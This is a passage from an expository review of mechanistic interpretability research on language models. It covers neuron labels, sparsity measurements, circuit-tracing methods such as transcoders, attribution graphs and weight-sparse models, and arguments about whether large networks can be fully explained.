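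Shone and Dunlap combined these readings with experiments in which they switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. They used the results to answer three old objections to studying neurons.

One objection was that neurons mix unrelated things. In only about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer did a neuron contribute two unrelated concepts at once. This fits the "John" example, where very different inputs led to one output. But the 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and the lens can only show what a vector does to words. A vector that clearly promotes "John" and "broccoli" would be easy to spot, while one that adds small amounts of fifty unrelated features might look like a single concept with some noise.

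Another objection was that each layer seems to represent concepts in its own way. If so, researchers would need a different dictionary for every layer and could not easily tell how a neuron relates to one many layers later. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would make long-range connections easier to read, because researchers could compare a neuron's output vector directly with what a distant neuron responds to. Anyone tracing a particular circuit would still have to check for exceptions.

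The last objection was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they are. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still see what each one contributed. If the fact is who wrote the fourth Gospel, for example, one could imagine some neurons that promote biblical names, others that promote apostles, and one that promotes "John".

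This weakens the assumption that a fact must be localised to be readable. It also makes an explanation naming one of these neurons incomplete, even if the neuron's label is perfect. Shone and Dunlap found several paths by which a model recalls a fact, so ablating one path may leave the answer unchanged.

The J-lens describes a layer's average influence, but a neuron's effect on a particular prompt depends on what else the model is processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy measurements at some token positions also corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts a layer's activations into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, so some readings from the original lens may need revising.

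### A smaller share of a larger number

Tigges and colleagues' pruning result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron processes every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%, the same increase as in Tigges and colleagues' experiment.

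In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
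| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends are real. The share is more useful for judging whether a model uses its neurons selectively, but the number matters more for the length of an explanation. A person reading one label per second would need more than three days to get through 286,000 neurons, and that would cover the prediction of a single token.

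These numbers probably overstate how many neurons a good explanation would need. The test keeps neurons with strong activations, and some of those may have little effect on the output. It is also designed to preserve the model's predictions in general, whereas someone may only want to know why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. But leaving out a larger percentage of neurons does not by itself make an explanation shorter.

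The title *LLMs are not already clean* is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The test measures sparsity, which is only part of what Cammarata means by "clean". A network could use 286,000 neurons on a token and still have a clear label for every one of them. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels to test the 90% figure.

The results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depend on how one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. They left the shared expert untouched, and including its neurons raises the share to about 18% of all active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, the model stayed within the same limit with 12% of them. The model is sparse by any of these measures, but the highest figure is more than twice the lowest.

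Neurons in mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, because their strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens. But the router had already sorted the tokens. If it sends mostly place names to one expert, even a neuron that responds to many kinds of token will seem to specialise in place names. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting.

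Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. Its router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not carry over. Even where it does, the router's sorting is part of how the network works, so an explanation can use it as long as it doesn't attribute the router's distinctions to the neuron.

### Does it matter which texts researchers use?

A description may work on ordinary text but fail on the inputs people most want to understand. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but argues that its conclusions depend on the documents and prompts it used. One reason to study a network's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen, and success on familiar text is limited evidence that a description will help with this.

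The post suggests harder tests, using prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, strings of nonsense, or rare tokens that make models behave strangely. Researchers could also use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and documents such as system prompts that developers have trained the model to take especially seriously. In each case, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could from the prompt alone.

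That last requirement is useful. If a prompt is about Denver, the label "Colorado" adds little to what anyone could have guessed. The "John" neuron is more informative because it shows that two unrelated questions share a mechanism. A label would be even more useful if it let someone correctly predict an answer they had no reason to expect from the prompt.

There is also evidence that neurons are not the best units, even if many are readable. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a basic unit of meaning should account accurately for the model's internal activity and stay clear when the text changes. In Gemma and Llama models, neither neurons nor commonly used learned features fully met both requirements. Other units were more accurate and stable, and easier to connect to a single idea. Neurons can still be good enough to study, so this result is compatible with the finding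 that short descriptions can predict the activity of many neurons.

### From a label to an explanation

The strongest reactions to Cammarata's essay came before Tigges and colleagues or Shone and Dunlap published their results. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an October article in MIT Technology Review in which several researchers questioned the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it offered little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the picture of interpretability much.

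The November papers partly answer Potts. The idea that neurons are readable was a hunch, but measurements now support it, as do descriptions that can stand in for a neuron's real activations. The papers do less to answer the complaint that the hard problems remain. Tigges and colleagues show that researchers can often say what a neuron does, but a prediction depends on what very many neurons do together.

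Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center made the sharpest objection. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neuron poles with one main job.

The centre's researchers could describe several neurons of their tiny, 432-parameter network but still could not derive its accuracy. Hilton's percentage is a judgement, not a measurement, but this result shows that the gap between describing neurons and explaining a network's performance is real and can be large.

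Cammarata has since said that some people took the claims too far. In the reply that *Media Monitor* reports, Cammarata does not present the work as a full solution and says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since nobody in it seems to think that a list of labelled neurons would explain everything a model does.

The label on neuron 2760 shows that it promotes "John", but explaining why Llama names John as the author of the fourth Gospel also requires showing which attention heads and earlier neurons activated it on this prompt, and how much it raised the logit for "John" relative to other answers. If the logit for "John" is 4 higher than the logit for "Mark" and the neuron contributes 0.6 of that difference, its label explains 15% of the difference. The other 85% comes from elsewhere in the model, and some of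 it may come from neurons with weak activations or no clear label.

Errors in the labels also compound. Suppose each label has an independent 95% chance of correctly describing what its neuron did on a given input. An explanation that depends on 20 neurons would then have all 20 labels right only 36% of the time. Some of the mistakes might be harmless, but the only way to find out is to change the neurons and see whether the prediction changes as it should if the explanation is right. Arora and colleagues built their neuron circuits for this kind of test, by tracing which neurons affect a particular output instead of labelling neurons one at a time.

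## How much of a language model's output do circuits account for?

To explain a whole prediction, researchers have to join parts of the model into a circuit and measure how much of the output the circuit accounts for. The parts can be attention heads, neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights, and each choice leaves out something different. The most complete circuits so far cover narrow tasks or come from weak models.

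### Moving a name

When Wang and colleagues published the name circuit in 2022, they knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Its 26 attention heads fall into seven groups. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the main ones work as follows:

1. At the second "John", two heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two others supply the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John".
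2. At the final "to", four heads pick up this signal and use it to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to.

The signal carries both the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more. The heads in the last group do copy the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

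A smaller circuit matched the model more closely than the 26-head circuit, whose faithfulness was 87%. It left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit, and it missed the model's logit difference by about 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit.

The researchers removed the same heads from a circuit and from the full model to expose what the smaller circuit lacked. If a circuit contains everything relevant, it should respond as the model does. The smaller circuit failed this test when they removed heads at random, but the larger one passed. They then searched for the most damaging sets of heads and found some whose removal left the larger circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is most of the original value. The researchers usually could not interpret any pattern in these sets.

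The account did help predict a mistake. Since the circuit detects a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also could not explain why the four heads in the middle step attend to the second "John", and they left the study of neurons for later work.

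### Layers that make up for each other

Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and could lead the rest to compensate.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated.

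For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct effect suggested, even though later layers also lost an input they may have needed. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less when that answer had less support.

When a layer in the middle of the model was ablated, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.6. A ranking based on ablation would place this layer below one that adds 0.8 but whose loss other layers don't make up for.

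An explanation of the original prediction should attribute the full 2.0 to the layer, because the backup was not contributing any of it at the time. An explanation of how the model would respond to damage should include the backup. Researchers need both for a complete explanation, and they can't get either from a single ablation.

The late MLP layers also raise a problem for neuron labels. McGrath and colleagues point out that these layers respond to the model's own computations, so their neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the text. A label based only on the passages that activate such a neuron could miss its function.

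### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues took the opposite approach to the name circuit, building circuits from the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and leaving the attention heads running. One task was subject-verb agreement, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

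Ablating each of the model's 458,752 neurons in turn would be slow, so the researchers estimated every neuron's importance from slopes:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × slope

The slope is how fast the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. A single backward pass, which runs the calculation in reverse, gives the slopes for all neurons. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "The parents" and 0.5 for "The parent", and the slope is 0.4, its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest scores.

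The slope at one point can be misleading because the logits do not change linearly. A standard remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP fixes the attention patterns and some other nonlinear factors at their values for the current input, which makes the rest of the calculation linear.

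Gated neurons need a further correction because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 1.76 and −3, as in the earlier example, their product is about −5.3. Multiplying each number by its slope gives −5.3 both times, which counts the product twice. RelP halves the slopes, so each number gets half the credit. These changes affect only the scores, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

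The choice of unit mattered even more than the scoring method. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP layer's output vector, which is the sum of the neurons' down vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Circuits made of the activations were about 100 times smaller. In Llama, each layer has 14,336 neurons and an output vector of 4,096 numbers. One active neuron usually changes nearly all of those numbers, so a circuit can keep the neuron's contribution with one activation but could need thousands of outputs to do the same. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations also make better units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

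With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences from the agreement task. Sparse autoencoder circuits needed about as many features. This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons controls the choice between "is" and "are", but the circuit leaves out the attention heads that bring information about the subject to the verb.

A person could read the labels of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but not the connections between neurons, because a circuit needs far more of them. When the researchers ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness.

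### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital. RelP identified 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

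They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the answer, in ways that fitted their labels, while the "state" group did not. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

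Some of the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as promoting words that end in "un". The six-part explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. The match is less surprising than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. They find it striking because the model and the units were different. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the match, since the researchers could not choose those changes by reading labels.

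### Learned features and their errors

A sparse autoencoder describes a list of activations x as a sum of a few features. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, it makes two calculations:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Sae(x) = W_dec f + b_dec

The first equation gives the strength of every feature on the list, which has many more entries than x. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 largest. The second equation multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training brings Sae(x) as close to x as possible while keeping few features active.

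The error is the difference between x and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, x − Sae(x). If x is (3, 2, 0.3) and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 3 times (1, 0, 0) plus 2 times (0, 1, 0), the error is (0, 0, 0.3). The rest of the model could depend on that third number, even though it is small.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a longer list of features would eventually remove the error, using autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They could predict a large part of the error, typically about half, by multiplying the input activation x by a fixed matrix. This part shrank as the autoencoders grew, so it probably includes features that larger autoencoders would learn.

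The unpredictable part of the error hardly shrank in the middle layers of the Gemma models when the number of active features stayed the same. A new autoencoder trained on this part fitted worse and had features that were harder to interpret than one trained on the predictable part. Still, each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. A better method for choosing features reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

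These results give a specific reason to doubt that larger autoencoders of the same kind would be enough to eliminate the error. They do not prove that some error will always remain, because the persistent part shrank somewhat in some other layers and future autoencoders may work differently. The matrix that predicts half of the error does not explain that half, because the matrix has no labels.

### Tracing a prediction through features

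An autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point in the network. Researchers use transcoders, like the one in the tiny language model, to follow a calculation through an MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

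Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea with the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of every later MLP layer. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) f_1 + W_(2→ℓ) f_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) f_ℓ

where f_1 holds the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and so on. This makes circuits shorter. In one prompt, an ordinary transcoder found a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers, and the cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer.

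The hardest test is to replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder and run the model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer model and 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. The altered model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

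To study a particular prompt, researchers add the error back in at every layer and keep the original model's attention patterns. The result matches the original exactly, but only because it includes the errors. They then draw an attribution graph, in which each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. For example, a "say Austin" feature might get 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error, so five sixths of its input would be explained.

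Small gaps in the explanation compound along a path. If 80% of the input is explained at each of two steps, only 64% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. In an example that Ameisen and colleagues treat as representative, features and tokens supplied 80% of the inputs, weighted by importance, and 61% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt.

The graphs are still too large to read, so the researchers cut them down further. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the weighted measure. Their usual setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

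The transcoder is a separate network, so it might reach the right output through different steps from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in the graph's version of the model with those in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. The effects became less similar over further layers, and larger transcoders did no better. The single "Copenhagen" step could also differ from what the original model does, if the original builds up the idea over seven layers.

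### Where the tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. For the Dallas question, they found both a path through Texas and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because they had predicted that specific answer.

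"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful cases captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Neuronpedia, other groups have since reimplemented the method for open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so outsiders can look for failures too.

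Attention causes many of the gaps in these graphs, which show what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter "B" in the question. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the main thing a researcher would want to know. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

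Errors can also hide what caused an output. Claude refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was error. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when these are needed to explain an output. Claude, for example, has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a name suppresses them. To explain why Claude makes up an answer about someone, researchers need to know why those features were off. Comparing a famous name with an invented one can reveal the missing features, but researchers have to think of making that comparison.

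### Does a direction always mean the same thing?

Autoencoders and transcoders describe activations as sums of directions. A circuit graph built from these directions is easy to read if each direction keeps the same meaning at any strength and in any combination. For example, increasing the "Texas" direction should represent Texas more strongly, and adding the "capital" direction should combine the two concepts.

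Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt trained one steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, including negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it was added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced a different behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third.

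One objection is that training can find odd directions that the model never uses by itself. Hewitt answers that directions from autoencoders are no more natural, that trained vectors often steer better, and, reasonably, that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. The experiments show that a direction can behave this way, but they don't measure how often the features in a circuit do.

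A "Texas" direction might have one effect at its normal strength and another at four times that strength. This possibility is most troubling for tests that use unusual strengths. Arora and colleagues multiplied activations by up to 4 in either direction, and Lindsey and colleagues pushed features to negative values. The same concern applies to neurons, since each one writes multiples of a single vector. Testing several strengths near the normal one would help to rule this out.

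### Training models with few connections

Researchers can train a model to be easier to interpret, instead of analyzing one that is already trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. This left each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

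"Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" searched for the smallest circuit that performed well on each of 20 simple coding tasks when all activations outside it were fixed at their averages. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not easily do the tasks without it.

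One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it selects the matching closing mark. Unlike the name circuit or Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, this account covers both the attention and the neurons.

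Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 20 tokens they give only 0.1, the same as one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

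The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then interpreted them by hand, taking about a day for each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach from circuits to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Removing more weights from a model of a fixed size makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not kept such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models.

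### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition works on a finished model and splits its weights into simple pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues at Goodfire applied a version called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. For example:

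[2 1; 1 2] = 1.5 × [1 1; 1 1] + 0.5 × [1 −1; −1 1]

The semicolons separate the rows of each matrix. For the input (1, 1), the second piece outputs zero, so the first produces the whole output. For (1, −1), the reverse is true. The matrix can be split in many other ways, such as by columns, but then both inputs would need both pieces. VPD looks for a split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

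VPD also tests strictly which pieces are needed for an input. The output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the pieces it treats as unneeded is removed, wholly or in part. A test that removes everything outside a circuit at once is weaker. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so that test could treat both as irrelevant. There are too many combinations to try them all, so during training VPD searches for the most damaging ones.

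In a summary narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers write that their results cast some doubt on the faithfulness of the circuits most other methods find. The example of the two cancelling pieces shows how a circuit could be unfaithful. Deliberate searches also found gaps in the name circuit that random tests had missed, which is a reason to take the researchers' doubt seriously.

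Under standard training, VPD gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders, and its parts were about as interpretable. It also split attention layers into parts that work across several heads, which transcoders can't do. As a demonstration, the researchers used their account of the weights to change how the model predicts emoticons.

Any difference between the pieces and the original weights goes into a remainder, so the pieces and the remainder always add up to the original weights. Even a full set of pieces doesn't explain the model until someone works out what they do together. Braun and colleagues have interpreted parts of the circuits for some prompts. They think the method is more or less ready for models that people care about, but the results so far come from a model less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

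### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The figures for these methods measure different things:

| Units | Best measure of what they explain | Main thing given up |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 87% of the logit difference on one type of sentence | The neurons |
| About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Nearly all of the logit difference on verb agreement | The attention heads, and a short account of the connections |
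| Cross-layer features in an 18-layer model | The same next token on 50% of selected prompts | Accuracy, and the reasons for attention patterns |
| Nodes in weight-sparse transformers | Near-perfect performance on simple coding tasks | The model's capability |
| Pieces of weights in a four-layer model | All the weights, including a small remainder | Evidence from large models |

The transcoder's 50% came from a harder test than the name circuit's 87%, so it is not a worse result. The transcoder's test required matching the model's choice among all possible tokens on varied text, with every MLP layer replaced. The name circuit's test required only favoring one of two names in sentences built from 15 templates, with every neuron still running. The heads in the name circuit would almost certainly have failed the transcoder's test.

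The comparison between neurons and learned features also depends on how the neurons are chosen. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features substantially outperformed neurons, but they chose the neurons by the strength of their activations. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output and found that these neurons matched autoencoder features. The second method is a fairer test of neurons because a neuron can be strongly active and have little effect on a particular answer. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, though a circuit made of them still omits the contributions of the neurons that weren't selected.

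Gao and colleagues have tried to combine a readable model with a capable one. They train a weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. If the translation is accurate, the sparse model's circuits can explain the ordinary model's behaviour. The early results are promising, but the translation can introduce errors, and the sparse model could compute the same activations in a different way. Researchers would therefore have to check the sparse model against the original, as they would a transcoder.

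## Does a large network's complexity rule out a complete explanation?

Better methods may close the gaps in today's circuits, or a complete explanation of a large model may be out of reach for any of three reasons. There might be no such explanation, because nothing shorter and clearer than the weights would give the same outputs. An explanation might exist but be impossible for anyone to find. Or researchers might be able to find one, but no person could understand it. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as an argument for all three.

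### How long would the explanation be?

Language models store an enormous number of facts, and most facts don't follow from other facts. Someone who knows every other capital city still can't work out that Paris is the capital of France. A complete account of a model therefore has to list the facts it stores, and that list might take up nearly as much space as the weights.

A rough estimate shows the scale, though its inputs are assumptions. Take a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, so that the weights fill 16 gigabytes. Suppose that each parameter holds 2 bits' worth of facts on average, and that a fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one answer out of about a million. The number of facts is then

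8 billion × 2 / 20 = 800 million

The answers alone would fill 2 gigabytes in the most compact code, an eighth the size of the weights. Written as ten-word English sentences of about 60 characters each, the facts would fill 48 gigabytes, three times the size of the weights. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 61 years to read them. If each parameter held only a tenth of a bit, the model would store 40 million facts, and reading them would take three years.

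This argument gives good reason to think that no person could take in the whole explanation, but little reason to think that no explanation exists. In the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton, the critic of Cammarata's essay, says that a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if there is no better one. Each entry is easy to understand, and researchers might need to describe the retrieval mechanism only once. Explaining a single answer would take only the entries that the model used.

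Narrow rules are harder to explain than facts because they act together. The arithmetic neuron that promotes numbers ending in 8 does not determine the model's answer by itself. Someone with a list of a million such rules could not predict the model's output without working out how they add up.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a stronger version of the size argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they suggest, the model itself could probably be far smaller and more efficient.

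A complete explanation of a large network doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, just as nobody expects a complete account of human anatomy to. A short description also isn't necessarily efficient to use. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights exactly. But using that description requires repeating the whole training, and it doesn't explain why AlphaZero prefers a particular move. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point with a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

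Something can be impossible to compress and still be easy to describe. A long string of random digits has no shorter exact description, but "these digits are random" covers everything important about it. Mathematicians measure this using a quantity called sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest description of an object's structure when the remaining details look random. An explanation of a network could describe the structure in its weights and treat the rest as noise. That might be enough to predict typical behaviour, but the exact logits also depend on the noise.

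Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument about what such a summary loses. They point out that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and where failure would often be dangerous. The name circuit in GPT-2 small supports this argument, since it reproduced few of the model's mistakes.

### Can the parts explain the whole?

Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly object that neural networks are complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. Such systems have emergent properties, which fewer of the same components would not show. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

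They also cite the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a group of components that seemed to carry it out. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed worse.

A property that is emergent in this sense can still be explained from the parts. No single neuron in the Pizza networks doubles an angle, yet Yip and colleagues explained the doubling from the neurons and their weights. Similarly, no single gas molecule has a pressure, but physicists derive pressure from the average motion of the molecules.

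Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after entire layers are removed. They take this as a sign that the organisation of the components matters more than the components themselves. The finding shows that researchers can't explain a network by studying each part in isolation. But other layers often compensate for a missing one, and an explanation based on the parts can include that compensation.

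Weather is hard to predict partly because small errors in the measurements grow. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) identifies the same sensitivity to small differences in neural networks, along with feedback and dependence on context. However, it finds all three in the training process, not in the calculations of a finished network. We may therefore be able to say what a neuron does even if we never learn why training produced it.

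Writing a long answer creates feedback, because each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. A tiny change in one logit can change a word, and that word can change everything after it. Someone could explain every token well and still be unable to predict the whole answer without running the model.

Biologists deal with complexity by explaining a system at several levels. A physiologist can explain circulation by treating the heart as a pump and leave the chemistry of its muscle cells to someone else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any machine that processes information:

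| Level | Question | Answer for the modular addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute? | The sum of two numbers modulo 113 |
| Algorithmic | By what steps? | It adds angles on several circles |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Particular weights, attention heads and ReLU neurons |

For a large language model, researchers know everything about the lowest level and little about the other two. An account of the upper levels could be much shorter, but only if the details it leaves out don't affect the model's predictions. Researchers can test this with causal scrubbing. Even Redwood Research's account of a small bracket classifier only partly passed this test.

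A trained network may not have clear upper levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. They accept that networks may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. Evidence from arithmetic supports the conjecture, but mathematicians already had the right concepts there, and nobody has tested it on most of what a language model does.

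### What can a neuroscientist learn about a microprocessor?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, down to its 3,510 transistors. They ran three video games on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour to be explained.

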